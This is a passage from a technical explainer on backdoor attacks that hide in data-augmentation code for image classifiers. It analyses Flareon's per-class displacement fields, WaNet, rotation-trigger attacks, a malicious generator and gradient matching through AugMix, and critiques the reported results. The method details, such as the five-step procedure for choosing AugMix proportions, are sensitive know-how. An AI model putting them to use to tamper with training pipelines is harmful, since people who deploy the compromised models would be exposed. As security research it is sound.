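A model never receives the original picture, so it has to recognise a field from the distorted image alone. It can do this because each field produces its own pattern of weakened and preserved contrasts between neighbouring pixels across the image. Suppose two adjacent pixels have brightness $p$ and $q$, and a field reads the left one from 0.4 pixels further right and the right one from 0.4 pixels further left. The new values are $0.6p + 0.4q$ and $0.4p + 0.6q$, which differ by only $0.2(q - p)$, so the contrast between the two pixels falls to a fifth, whatever the picture shows. A field that moves both reading points in the same direction preserves most of the contrast where the brightness changes steadily.

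Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the image and are therefore poor at using absolute position. This doesn't necessarily protect them from the backdoor, because each field also contains many small patterns of contrast that the other nine fields lack, and a filter can respond to one of these wherever it appears. This explains what information the distorted images contain, but doesn't establish which part of it a trained network uses.

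Averaging also blurs the image a little, but all ten fields blur it about equally, so the blur alone can't help a model tell the classes apart.

### Why the model learns the field as well as the picture

During training, the field for class $t$ occurs only in images with the label $t$. Whenever a field is present, it predicts the label perfectly:

$$\Pr\left[y = t \mid \text{field } t \text{ is present}\right] = 1.$$

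The training data never includes a cat picture with the dog field, so training never directly rewards or penalises either "cat" or "dog" as the answer. The attack depends entirely on which of the two the model gives for such a picture.

A model with two parameters, $w_c$ and $w_f$, shows how little the loss constrains this case. Suppose the model classifies pictures as cats or dogs by adding two terms. The picture's content contributes $+w_c$ for a dog and $-w_c$ for a cat. The field contributes $+w_f$ for the dog field, $-w_f$ for the cat field and nothing if there is no field. A positive sum $s$ means "dog", and the loss on a dog picture is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$.

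| | $w_c = 5,\ w_f = 0$ | $w_c = 5,\ w_f = 7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without a field | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Loss with the correct field | 0.0067 | 0.000006 |
| Average loss at $\rho = 80\%$ | 0.0067 | 0.0013 |
| Cat picture with the dog field | $-5$, so "cat" | $+2$, so "dog" |

Only the second model has a backdoor, but both classify every training image correctly and treat ordinary images identically. Their average losses differ by about 0.005, too little for anyone to notice in a training log.

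Shortcuts help explain why training ends up closer to the second. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training and is easier to learn than the intended features. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images that followed the same rule. When the images broke that rule, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. A person would say the task was about shape, but position predicted the label equally well in the training images.

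Geirhos and colleagues attribute such outcomes to the whole training procedure. Cross-entropy loss does little to make a network keep learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimisers favour simple functions. Architecture also matters, since a convolutional network could not have used position in the star and moon task. They caution that, outside simple cases, researchers cannot make strong claims about how these factors interact.

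Most natural shortcuts appear in both the training and the test images. If cows usually stand on grass in both, a network can score well without learning much about cows. Flareon's displacement fields, however, are absent from a fifth of the training images and from every image on which the victim measures accuracy. The model therefore has to learn the ordinary features too, and it does well on the usual test, which helps the attacker. If $\rho$ were 100%, the model would not need to learn those features and could fail on ordinary images, as a model did when Turner and colleagues patched a whole class.

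### How easy a feature has to be

Calling a feature "easier to learn" can be circular if the only evidence is that a network learned it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, avoided this by controlling two properties separately. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated data with two features, made one up to 64 times as strong in the input as the other, and compared the trained networks with the statistically best classifier.

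When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, the networks relied mainly on the more available one. They still relied too much on a sufficiently available feature when it was right only 85% of the time and a less available one was right 90% of the time. Linear models showed hardly any of this bias. A single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to cause it, and deeper networks showed more of it. In a test on images that each contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard 18-layer network relied on the colour of the larger shape even when the colour of the smaller one predicted the label better.

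Flareon's distortion resembles a less predictive but more available feature. A CIFAR-10 model that used only the fields would classify the distorted 80% of the training images correctly and guess on the rest, for a total accuracy of about 82%. The content of the pictures is more predictive overall, since good classifiers reach about 95%. If only predictivity mattered, a model should rely mainly on content.

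It is harder to say whether a field is also more available than a dog's appearance. The field covers the whole image, and Hermann and colleagues found that features with a large area are more available. But it changes each pixel only slightly, and their experiments did not include distortions or a feature that is sometimes missing. Their results make the shortcut explanation plausible for Flareon, but the direct evidence has to come from the attack success rate.

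### What strong augmentation adds

Geirhos and colleagues recommend augmentation as a remedy for shortcuts. For example, if objects appear at random angles during training, a network can't use the angle to identify them. Flareon uses the same part of the pipeline to create a shortcut, and the legitimate augmentation helps it. The pipeline applies the legitimate changes before Flareon's label-dependent distortion, so they make only the content of the picture harder to learn from. Qin and colleagues argue that the distortion therefore becomes relatively easier to learn from.

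In the two-number model so far, the picture has always indicated the correct class. Suppose instead that heavy cropping and recolouring leave 10% of the images looking more like the other animal. The best value for the content on images without a field is then $w_c = \log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$, because a higher value would make the model too confident in its mistakes.

For a dog picture that now looks like a cat and carries the dog field, the sum is $w_f - 2.2$. With $w_f = 1$, the sum is $-1.2$ and the loss is high (1.46), so training raises $w_f$. With $w_f = 6$, the sum is 3.8 and the loss is only 0.02, because the field now outweighs the content. A real cat with the dog field produces the same sum, so the model classifies it as a dog with a probability of 98%.

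So training includes images that are close to a real cat with the dog field, though never exactly that. Turner and colleagues had to create such misleading images deliberately, but strong augmentation produces a milder version with no extra work by the attacker. Real networks don't simply add two numbers, but if the account is right, Flareon should work less well when the victim switches the other augmentations off.

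### Fields that change during training

Random fields are not the easiest ones for a particular network to recognise. Qin and colleagues therefore also describe a learned variant, in which the code improves the fields while the model trains. It treats the values in the fields as further adjustable numbers and moves them in the direction that lowers the same loss:

$$\tau \leftarrow P_\epsilon\big(\tau - \alpha_\tau \nabla_\tau \ell\big).$$

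Here $\alpha_\tau$ is the step size, and $P_\epsilon$ is a projection, which moves fields that exceed the bound $\epsilon$ back to the nearest permitted values. Without the bound, the fields could grow until people noticed the distortion. Because the weights and the fields adapt to each other, a weaker distortion can become as recognisable to the network as a stronger random one. In the software that accompanies the paper, Qin and colleagues list a bound of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, 0.01 for CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and 0.2 for tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet).

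The code stops updating the fields after a sixtieth of the training steps, which would be the first five epochs of a 300-epoch run. The model then has the rest of the run to learn the fixed fields.

The added computation is small. An ordinary backward pass already calculates gradients from the loss back to the model's first layer. To reach the fields, it has to continue through that layer to the image and then through the sampling function. If this made a step 10% slower, the whole run would take less than 0.2% longer, because so few steps include the extra work.

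Learned fields have drawbacks for an attacker, however. Besides reading labels and changing images, which is all that fixed fields require, the code has to read gradients after the backward pass, so the tampering extends further into the training step. The attacker also can't know a learned field's final values in advance, unlike those of a fixed field, because the training run sets them on the victim's computer. An attacker who can't observe the run must get the final values some other way or hope that the initial ones still work.

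The sampling function may also leave a small trace, because two runs with the same data and settings could end with slightly different fields and weights. According to the function's PyTorch documentation, its gradient calculation can vary between runs on graphics cards that use CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, and this variation is not easy to switch off.

### Shifting pixels or adding a pattern

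The code could instead add a fixed pattern $\delta_c$ to each image of class $c$, which would also predict the label perfectly. The difference between the altered and the original image would then be the same for every picture in the class. With a displacement field it depends on the picture. For a small shift $d_c$, it is roughly the shift multiplied by the local slope of the brightness:

$$T_c(x) - x \approx d_c \cdot \nabla x.$$

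The slope is positive in some pictures and negative in others, so these differences largely cancel out in an average of many images of a class. An added pattern, by contrast, remains in the average and becomes easy to see. Each pixel's new brightness also lies between the values of the surrounding pixels, apart from special cases at the border, so the code introduces no impossible colours.

However, an added pattern should be easier for the model to learn than a distortion. A linear classifier can detect it by comparing each image with the pattern, and Hermann and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which networks favoured features with such a simple relation to the label. A distortion is therefore harder to notice but should be somewhat less available to the model.

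*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced the idea of using a distortion as a trigger. It places a 4 by 4 grid of control points over the image, moves each point by a small random amount and interpolates smoothly between them. The result looks like a photograph printed on slightly stretched rubber. Flareon draws a separate displacement for each pixel, so its distortion is much rougher at first, though each shift is small.

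To test how visible their trigger was, Nguyen and Tran used 25 pictures of traffic signs and an altered copy of each. They explained the attack to 40 people, who then judged which images were genuine. The participants were wrong in 28.0% of their answers, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger, including patches and blended patterns. They missed 38.6% of the altered images, while guessing would miss half. These figures are for smooth distortions and apply only partly to Flareon's rougher ones.

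The two attacks also train the model differently:

| | WaNet | Flareon |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The whole training process | The augmentation code |
| Fields | One | One for each class |
| Label of an image with the trigger | Changed to the attacker's target | Correct |
| Share of images with the trigger | 10% | 80% |
| Choice of target after training | None | Any class |

Another 20% of WaNet's training images carry a different, randomly disturbed field and keep their correct labels. Nguyen and Tran added these after finding that models trained without them had high accuracy and attack success rates but responded to small pixel-level artefacts rather than the shape of the distortion. A detector that searches for patch triggers found the backdoor in those models. In Flareon, the fields of the other classes should have a similar effect. All ten fields leave artefacts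 from the averaging, so a model has to distinguish the fields themselves to benefit from them.

With a single trigger and one target class, WaNet had an attack success rate of 99.55% on CIFAR-10 and a clean accuracy of 94.15%. Its results on face photographs are more relevant to the shortcut explanation. When every triggered image had the same target, the attack success rate was 99.33%, although the model classified only 78.99% of ordinary images correctly. When the target was the class listed after the image's true class, the rate fell to 78.58%, almost the same as the clean accuracy of 78.73%. In that version the trigger alone doesn't determine the answer. The model also has to recognise the image's class, so its usual classification errors lower the attack success rate.

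*FLARE* (2024), a paper on removing poisoned images from datasets, shows that the link between a trigger and its target isn't always simpler to learn than the ordinary features, as many purification methods assume. The assumption is especially likely to fail when the target depends on the image's original class. Flareon has many targets, but they don't depend on the original class. The distortion field for "dog" means "dog" on any picture, so the any-to-any backdoor amounts to ten simple rules.

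Attacks with several targets usually need false labels. *FFCBA Feature-based Full-target Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which introduces a clean-label attack, describes all earlier multi-target attacks this way. That description is too broad if it includes attacks through training code, because Flareon keeps every label correct and had been public for almost three years by then.

Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 images with WaNet's smooth distortion on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The attack still succeeded on 96% of the photographs. Flareon's random fields vary from one pixel to the next, so photographing or resizing an image would probably average much of the signal away. The fields suit an attacker who can submit image files directly, at the resolution the model expects.

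## What the experiments with label-dependent distortion show

In their 2022 preprint, Qin and colleagues tested Flareon on three datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 and tiny-ImageNet come with ready-made classes. For CelebA, they combined three yes-or-no attributes of each face into eight classes, as Nguyen and Tran did when testing WaNet. The defaults were ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and the settings $\beta = 2$ and $\rho = 80\%$.

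| | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 8 | 200 |
| Training images | 50,000 | about 163,000 | 100,000 |
| Epochs with fixed fields | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Appearances of each field in a run, on average | 1,400,000 | about 814,000 | 160,000 |
| Clean accuracy without the attack | 96.14% | 78.92% | 58.84% |

The number of appearances follows from the other rows and the default $\rho$. On CIFAR-10 it is $50{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 350 / 10 = 1.4$ million. On tiny-ImageNet each field appears about a ninth as often, and the model has to distinguish twenty times as many fields.

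### How much distortion the attack needs

Qin and colleagues measure distortion by the L2 distance between an image and its distorted copy, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, three for each pixel. If these values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, a distance of 1.99 changes each value by $1.99/\sqrt{3072} = 0.036$, or about 9 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A distance of 0.39 changes each by about 2 steps.

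| Fields on CIFAR-10 | L2 distance | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $\beta = 1$ | 1.99 | 94.49% | 98.82% |
| Fixed, $\beta = 2$ | 1.65 | 94.43% | 97.88% |
| Fixed, $\beta = 4$ | 1.27 | 94.11% | 90.08% |
| Fixed, $\beta = 8$ | 0.92 | 94.10% | 82.51% |
| Learned, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 0.88 | 95.34% | 94.31% |
| Learned, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.67 | 95.15% | 91.76% |
| Learned, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.39 | 95.10% | 84.23% |

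With fixed fields, halving the distance lowers the success rate by about 16 percentage points. Learned fields do much better for the same amount of distortion. At a distance of about 0.9, the learned field succeeds 94.31% of the time, compared with 82.51% for the fixed one. But a blind attacker can't know a learned field's final values.

On CelebA the attack success rate was above 99% in every setting, even with learned fields and a distance of only 0.11. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A distance of 0.11 is enough to change about 790 of these values by one step each, while even a 64 by 64 pixel photograph has 12,288 values. Unless the changes are concentrated in a few places, saving the image would round most of them away, and the trigger might no longer work.

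L2 distance is also an imperfect measure of what people notice. In one test, Qin and colleagues replaced the distortion with an added pixel pattern at the same L2 distance, and they describe the result as visibly noisy. If two changes of equal distance can look so different, the distances in the table say only which of two distortions of the same kind is stronger. A study like Nguyen and Tran's, in which people tried to pick out the altered images, would be better evidence. (One caption in the preprint says that a larger $\beta$ makes the trigger more visible. The measured distances fall as $\beta$ grows, so the caption seems to have it backwards.)

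### The steep rise on tiny-ImageNet

The default settings work much less well on tiny-ImageNet, where the attack success rate is 74.23%. It depends heavily on $\rho$, the share of each batch that the code distorts:

| Share distorted ($\rho$) | Success, $\beta = 2$ | Success, $\beta = 1$ | Clean accuracy, $\beta = 2$ | Clean accuracy, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 43.75% | 94.72% | 57.76% | 57.85% |
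| 80% | 74.23% | 98.44% | 57.23% | 57.14% |
| 85% | 94.27% | 99.72% | 56.99% | 55.36% |
| 90% | 96.57% | 99.72% | 55.06% | 54.05% |

With $\beta = 2$, raising the share of distorted images, $\rho$, from 70% to 85% more than doubles the success rate. Each class has 500 training images, so the code distorts 350 of them per epoch at 70% and 425 at 85%. The model therefore sees each field only about a fifth more often, which hardly seems enough to explain the jump. But the number of undistorted images falls by half, from 150 to 75. Only these images require the model to classify by content alone, so their number may matter more. The experiment can't show which number matters more because $\rho$ changes both. Training for longer at 70% would help to separate the two effects, since the model would see each field more often while the proportion of undistorted images stayed the same.

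These results weaken the claim that the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the dataset. When Qin and colleagues compare Flareon with other attacks, they give its success rate on tiny-ImageNet as 94.27%, obtained with $\rho = 85\%$. They could test several shares to see which worked, but an attacker who never observes the training run can't. The attacker could instead choose $\beta = 1$, which gave at least 94.72% at all four shares, and accept a distance of 6.35 instead of 4.53 at the default share. The code could also count the classes in the victim's data and raise $\rho$ when there are many, but the rule for doing so would have to work on datasets the attacker has never tried.

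Learned fields also help here. At a distance of only 1.40, they succeeded 79.14% of the time, slightly more often than the default fixed fields, but clean accuracy was lower, at 55.42%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

On tiny-ImageNet with $\beta = 2$, the attack lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 percentage points at $\rho = 70\%$ and by 3.8 points at 90%. The last increase in $\rho$, from 85% to 90%, is a poor trade-off for the attacker because it raises attack success by 2.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points.

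On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with RandAugment falls from 96.14% to 95.35%. This drop of 0.79 points means about a fifth more mistakes. With AutoAugment, accuracy falls from 96.05% to 95.16%. A victim who already uses one of these methods could notice the loss by comparing the model with an earlier one. But someone who adopts the tampered package as their first strong augmentation would probably be pleased with it, since a model without augmentation reached only 92.26%.

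On CelebA, the model with the default attack was more accurate than the one without it (80.11% compared with 78.92%). This probably reflects variation of about a point from run to run rather than a benefit from the attack. The preprint's tables show similar variation on CIFAR-10, with attack success rates between 94.12% and 97.88% at $\beta = 2$ and $\rho = 80\%$. Qin and colleagues ran each configuration three times for their plots of $\beta$ and $\rho$, but the tables give single values with no range, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

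### Removing the other augmentations

If strong augmentation helps the attack by making pictures harder to classify, the attack should weaken without it. That is what happened on CIFAR-10:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flareon with RandAugment | 95.35% | 94.12% |
| Flareon with AutoAugment | 95.16% | 97.01% |
| Flareon without other augmentation | 78.23% | 65.91% |
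| Added pixel patterns instead of distortion | 88.27% | 99.42% |

Clean accuracy without other augmentation was 14 points below the 92.26% of an unattacked model trained the same way. Qin and colleagues suggest that unaltered pictures may contain even stronger shortcuts than the fields, so the model overfits, learning details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. This could explain the lower success rate, but it doesn't explain the loss of accuracy very well, because the unattacked model's training pictures contained the same shortcuts.

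The fields probably contribute to the loss of accuracy too. Once the model recognises them, the distorted images have a low training loss and add little to what it learns about content, so it has to learn content mainly from the undistorted fifth of each batch. Without crops and recolouring, these images look the same each time they appear, so the model can memorise them. Accuracy close to 100% on the undistorted training images would make memorisation the likely cause.

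This weakness may matter little in practice. The attacker hides the distortion inside an augmentation package, so a victim who runs it will usually run the legitimate augmentations as well.

The results with added pixel patterns support another part of the shortcut explanation. The patterns should be easier to learn than the distortion, and they did succeed more often. They also lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points compared with the distortion, as expected if a very easy shortcut causes the model to learn less about the image content. The distortion is the better choice for an attacker because its success rate is only about 5 points lower and a victim is much more likely to accept the resulting model.

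### Other networks and training settings

Three other networks gave similar results on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 94.15% for ResNet-50, a deeper version of the default network, and 94.35% for SENet-18, which learns how much weight to give each of its internal channels. MobileNet V2, a small network designed for phones, had the highest rate, 97.28%, but also lost the most clean accuracy, 0.75 points, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50 and 0.25 for SENet-18. Qin and colleagues also report that the backdoor still worked when they varied the batch size and the learning rate.

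All four networks are convolutional. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and encode each patch's position. A displacement field is fixed to positions in the image, so a transformer might learn it more easily than a convolutional network, but these experiments don't test that.

### What the success rate counts

Qin and colleagues calculate a single success rate for an any-to-any backdoor by averaging over all target classes. For each target, the average includes pictures that already belong to that class, such as a picture of a truck distorted with the truck field.

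The model assigns each picture to one class, and that class is always one of the possible targets. A model that ignores the fields therefore scores exactly $1/|C|$, where $|C|$ is the number of classes, regardless of its accuracy. This is 10% on CIFAR-10, 12.5% on CelebA and 0.5% on tiny-ImageNet.

Removing these cases is simple when the classes are of equal size. If $s$ is the published rate for a target and $s_{\text{own}}$ is the rate for pictures that already belong to it, the rate for the other pictures is

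$$s' = \frac{|C|\, s - s_{\text{own}}}{|C| - 1}.$$

The preprint includes a matrix of success rates for every pair of true class and target on CIFAR-10. For target class 9, trucks in the usual numbering, Qin and colleagues obtained an average of 96.33%, and practically all pictures of trucks counted as successes. Without them the rate is

$$\frac{10 \times 96.33 - 100}{9} = 95.92\%.$$

The published figure is therefore 0.4 points too high. The correction grows as the success rate falls, so the 82.51% for $\beta = 8$ could be as low as 80.6%, and the 65.91% without other augmentation could be as low as 62.1%. On tiny-ImageNet the correction is at most about 0.3 points, because only one target in 200 is the picture's own class. These corrections don't change the order of the results.

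Averaging over targets also hides how well the attack works for each one. The default 74.23% on tiny-ImageNet could mean that every field works about three times in four, or that roughly 148 fields always work and 52 never do. The difference matters to an attacker who needs one particular target.

### Comparison with other attacks

The preprint says Flareon's success rates can't be compared with those of most earlier attacks, because those attacks have a single target class or a fixed mapping. One trigger that sends every input to the same class is easier to learn than 200 triggers with different targets.

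The comparison covers WaNet, the attack by Turner and colleagues, and three others. LIRA (2021) trains a generative model to produce a separate trigger for each image. Sleeper Agent (2022) makes small changes to a fraction of the training images so that the model misclassifies one source class as the target. Narcissus (2022) is a clean-label attack with a single target. Each pair of figures shows clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

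| Attack | Possible targets | CIFAR-10 | tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | One class | 95.06%, 99.24% | 57.05%, 86.98% |
| LIRA | The next class | 70.24%, 100% | 58%, 59% |
| Sleeper Agent | One class, from one source | 90.16%, 77.44% | 56.92%, 6.00% |
| Turner and colleagues | One class | 89.30%, 98.47% | 57.03%, 9.84% |
| Narcissus | One class | 95.07%, 98.44% | 64.65%, 85.81% |
| Flareon | Any class | 95.21%, 98.81% | 56.99%, 94.27% |

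The comparison is even less exact because the figures come from different experiments. Qin and colleagues reproduced the CIFAR-10 results with the attacks' official code. On tiny-ImageNet, they took the figures for LIRA and Narcissus from the original papers and those for Sleeper Agent and the attack by Turner and colleagues from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences. The Narcissus model is also larger than ResNet-18, which probably accounts for much of its higher clean accuracy.

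The Flareon paper's abstract claims better clean accuracy than attacks that control more of the training. On CIFAR-10, Flareon's clean accuracy is about 0.15 points higher than that of WaNet and Narcissus, but its own results vary by much more than that. On tiny-ImageNet, it is slightly lower than WaNet's. A better test would be to train each model with and without the attack under the same augmentation and report the difference. The paper's code can also train a single-target version of Flareon, which would make the success rates easier to compare.

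The main result is on tiny-ImageNet, where Flareon averages 94.27% over 200 possible targets, while WaNet reaches 86.98% for one. But Flareon has to distort 85% of the training images to do this, far more than WaNet does.

### Later attacks and missing replications

No independent team appears to have published a replication of these results. Two attacks from 2026 are related, but neither repeats the experiment.

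*Checkerboard* (2026) supports the idea that an attacker can design a trigger without seeing any data. The attacker adds a checkerboard pattern to some stored images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. The pattern comes from a formula, with no need to train a model first. The derivation uses a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio, which measures how easily a quantity separates two groups:

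$$\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the mean and variance of the quantity for clean images, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are those for triggered images. To see why a checkerboard does well, suppose the quantity is the total brightness of the pixels on light squares minus that of the pixels on dark squares. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the two totals nearly cancel and the variance is small. An added checkerboard raises one total and lowers the other, which shifts the mean a lot. Flareon's random fields aren't designed to exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels. *Checkerboard* also alters stored images and aims at a single class, so it provides no evidence about any-to-any backdoors or tampered code.

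*Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) is closer in method because it uses augmentation operations for an attack. "Long-tailed" refers to datasets in which a few classes have most of the images. All its experiments have one target class, and it compares its attack with four others, including WaNet but not Flareon.

### Conditions outside the tests

The largest images in the main results are small by current standards, and no test uses the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. Neighbouring pixels tend to be more alike in a high-resolution photograph, so a half-pixel shift changes them less and leaves a weaker signal. More classes also mean more fields to learn, and the tiny-ImageNet results already show how much this can weaken the attack.

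The models also started from random weights, whereas many people fine-tune a model that already recognises common objects. Such a model may classify most training images correctly from the start, so the loss is low and training is less likely to teach it the fields. The blind attack worked well on fine-tuned ImageNet models, but its false labels kept the loss high. Fine-tuning is also usually much shorter than 350 epochs.

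Language models would need a different attack. The distortion reads brightness between two neighbouring pixels, but there is nothing comparable between two neighbouring words.

Finally, the experiments apply the trigger directly to the image that the model classifies. They don't include photographed or resized images, or images that a service has compressed as JPEGs. Photographing and resizing could weaken the trigger, as could JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. An attacker could measure the effect of resizing and compression on their own computer before relying on the trigger, and researchers could do the same with the published code.

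## Backdoors through generated images and chosen randomness

Flareon's code never changes a label, and the label still describes the picture after the distortion. Some attacks through augmentation code meet only one of these conditions, or neither. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built three attacks in *Augmentation Backdoors*. One changes labels, and another keeps the label but replaces the picture with one of a different class. The last produces only ordinary augmented images with correct labels, and plants the backdoor through its choice of random numbers.

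### An ordinary transform as the trigger

The simplest attack is BadNets with a rotation, a blur or a colour inversion in place of the patch. The code attacks each image in a batch with a fixed probability, for example by rotating it 45 degrees and setting its label to class 0. The labels on disk stay correct, but the model trains on a false label for every attacked image that doesn't already belong to class 0. After training, an attacker can make the model assign any picture to class 0 by rotating it 45 degrees.

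Rance and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Each pair of figures gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, then the attack success rate.

| Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | −0.49, 98.51% | −1.97, 98.73% | −3.16, 91.94% |
| Rotation by 45° | −0.10, 99.97% | +0.23, 100% | −0.68, 100% |
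| Inverted colours | +0.02, 100% | −0.38, 98.96% | −0.59, 95.91% |
| Gaussian blur | −0.03, 100% | −0.06, 100% | −0.68, 100% |
| CutMix with an image of class 0 | −0.42, 80.78% | 0.00, 99.34% | −0.69, 99.33% |
| CutMix with an image of another class | −0.56, 84.16% | +0.13, 99.48% | −0.64, 99.23% |

CutMix probably does worse on MNIST because most of a digit image is black, so a pasted rectangle may change nothing. It is also the hardest of the six to spot in code review, because legitimate CutMix code changes labels too. A reviewer who sees the label change would still have to notice that the new label is wrong.

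The trigger has to be the transform itself, which limits the attack. An attacker cannot invert the colours of a real traffic sign, although Rance and colleagues point out in the 2023 workshop version that an attacker could invert a file before uploading it to a service that filters images. Transforms such as blur also occur by accident. A model that assigns every blurred photograph to class 0 would fail on ordinary out-of-focus pictures, and a victim who tests for that would find the fault. If the victim's other augmentation code also blurs or rotates images and keeps their labels, that code works against the backdoor.

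### A picture of a 0 with the label "1"

Some pipelines create new training images with a generative model. Rance and colleagues modified one called DAGAN, which takes a real image and a list of random numbers and returns a new image of the same class. DAGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), meaning its generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones.

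The attacker trains the generator to behave normally for every digit except 1. For a share $p$ of the ones in its training data, the attacker asks for a picture of a 0 with a trigger pattern, and for the rest an ordinary 1. The victim's pipeline then feeds in a 1, sometimes gets back a triggered 0 and attaches the label of the original image, which is "1". The classifier learns to read a triggered 0 as a 1. (The formula in the preprint has the two digits the wrong way round, but the text and the example images agree on this direction.)

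Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because the code doesn't modify any labels. But an image of a 0 labeled "1" doesn't meet the usual definition of clean-label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) requires "semantically correct labels", and *Narcissus* (2022) requires labels that look correct to a person.

Here too, the model receives the same training example as in BadNets, with the same high loss and the same gradient. BadNets adds a patch to an image of a 0 and changes its label to "1", while the generator turns an image of a 1 into a patched 0 and keeps the label. The label is unaltered only in the sense that it still matches the file on disk. This helps the attacker evade a program that compares labels before and after augmentation, but not a person who looks at the augmented images.

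*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack that adds an imperceptible trigger to generated images of the target class. The images still belong to that class, so their labels are correct.

Rance and colleagues trained classifiers on the output of generators with three values of $p$. They used MNIST and 50 classes from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

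| Share $p$ | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, attack success | Omniglot, clean accuracy | Omniglot, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generator | 99.25% | 0% | 84.14% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75.91% | 38.60% | 53.10% | 73.33% |
| 0.5 | 83.30% | 99.65% | 29.66% | 53.33% |
| 0.75 | 60.33% | 85.12% | 26.21% | 100% |

In their workshop slides, Rance and colleagues say that $p = 0.5$ gave the best results. That is true on MNIST, but on Omniglot $p = 0.5$ gave the lowest success rate. All three Omniglot success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so they may come from as few as 15 images.

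Their explanation for MNIST is that a generator trained on an uneven split either always adds the trigger or never does, and the minority quarter of the examples only disrupts its training. This only partly fits the figures. If the generator never added the trigger at $p = 0.25$, the success rate would be near zero, not 38.60%. If it always added the trigger at $p = 0.75$, the classifier would see no ordinary images of the digit 1, but 1s make up only about a ninth of the digits, too few to explain the 39-point fall in clean accuracy on their own.

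The backdoored MNIST classifier gets one digit in six wrong, which no victim would accept. It is unclear how much of the lost accuracy is due to the backdoor, because the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on the output of an honest DAGAN. Rance and colleagues suspect that the task is difficult. An honest DAGAN can copy the features of an image without identifying its class, whereas the malicious one has to recognise a 1 and then draw a different digit from scratch. The attacker also needs to know the victim's classes in advance to train the malicious DAGAN. The advantage for the attacker is that the backdoor is in the generator's weights, so nobody can find it by reading the code.

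### Giving ordinary images a backdoor gradient

The optimiser receives only the gradient, not the images or labels, so two batches with the same gradient change the weights in the same way. An attacker can therefore look for ordinary images with correct labels whose gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. This technique is called gradient matching.

Rance and colleagues apply it through AugMix, an augmentation method by Hendrycks and colleagues (2020). AugMix puts an image through several short chains of simple transforms, blends the results and blends that mixture with the original:

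$$x' = m\,x + (1 - m)\sum_i w_i\, C_i(x).$$

Here $C_i(x)$ is the image after chain $i$, and honest code draws the proportions $m$ and $w_i$ at random. The malicious code chooses them in five steps:

1. It makes a private copy of the batch, adds the trigger to the images and gives them the target label.
2. It computes the gradient $g^*$ of this poisoned copy on a surrogate, a second model that the code trains alongside the victim's because it can't see the victim's own.
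3. It applies AugMix to the original batch with random proportions and computes the gradient $g$ of the result, using the correct labels.
4. It adjusts the proportions by gradient descent to make $\lVert g^* - g \rVert^2$ smaller, and repeats this 200 times.
5. It discards the poisoned copy and passes on the ordinary batch with the final proportions.

A model with two weights shows what the selection achieves. Suppose that a batch has two images and that the augmentation code can produce two versions of each, A and B. The gradients for the first image are $(2, 0)$ in version A and $(-1, 1)$ in version B. Those for the second are $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 2)$. The gradient of the batch is the average:

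| First image | Second image | Gradient of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $(1.5, -0.5)$ |
| A | B | $(1, 1)$ |
| B | A | $(0, 0)$ |
| B | B | $(-0.5, 1.5)$ |

Honest code produces each combination a quarter of the time, so the average gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and with a step size of 0.1 both weights fall by 0.05 per step on average. Suppose the poisoned copy has the gradient $g^* = (-0.5, 1.5)$. Code that always picks version B for both images raises the first weight by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.15, as the poisoned copy would. Both images are ordinary augmented images with correct labels, and honest code would produce the same pair in one batch out of four.

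Rance and colleagues describe the resulting images as "in-distribution", meaning that standard AugMix could have produced them, however rarely. This is true only if the proportions $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1, and $m$ lies between 0 and 1. The published algorithm has no step that enforces these conditions during the search.

### When no match exists

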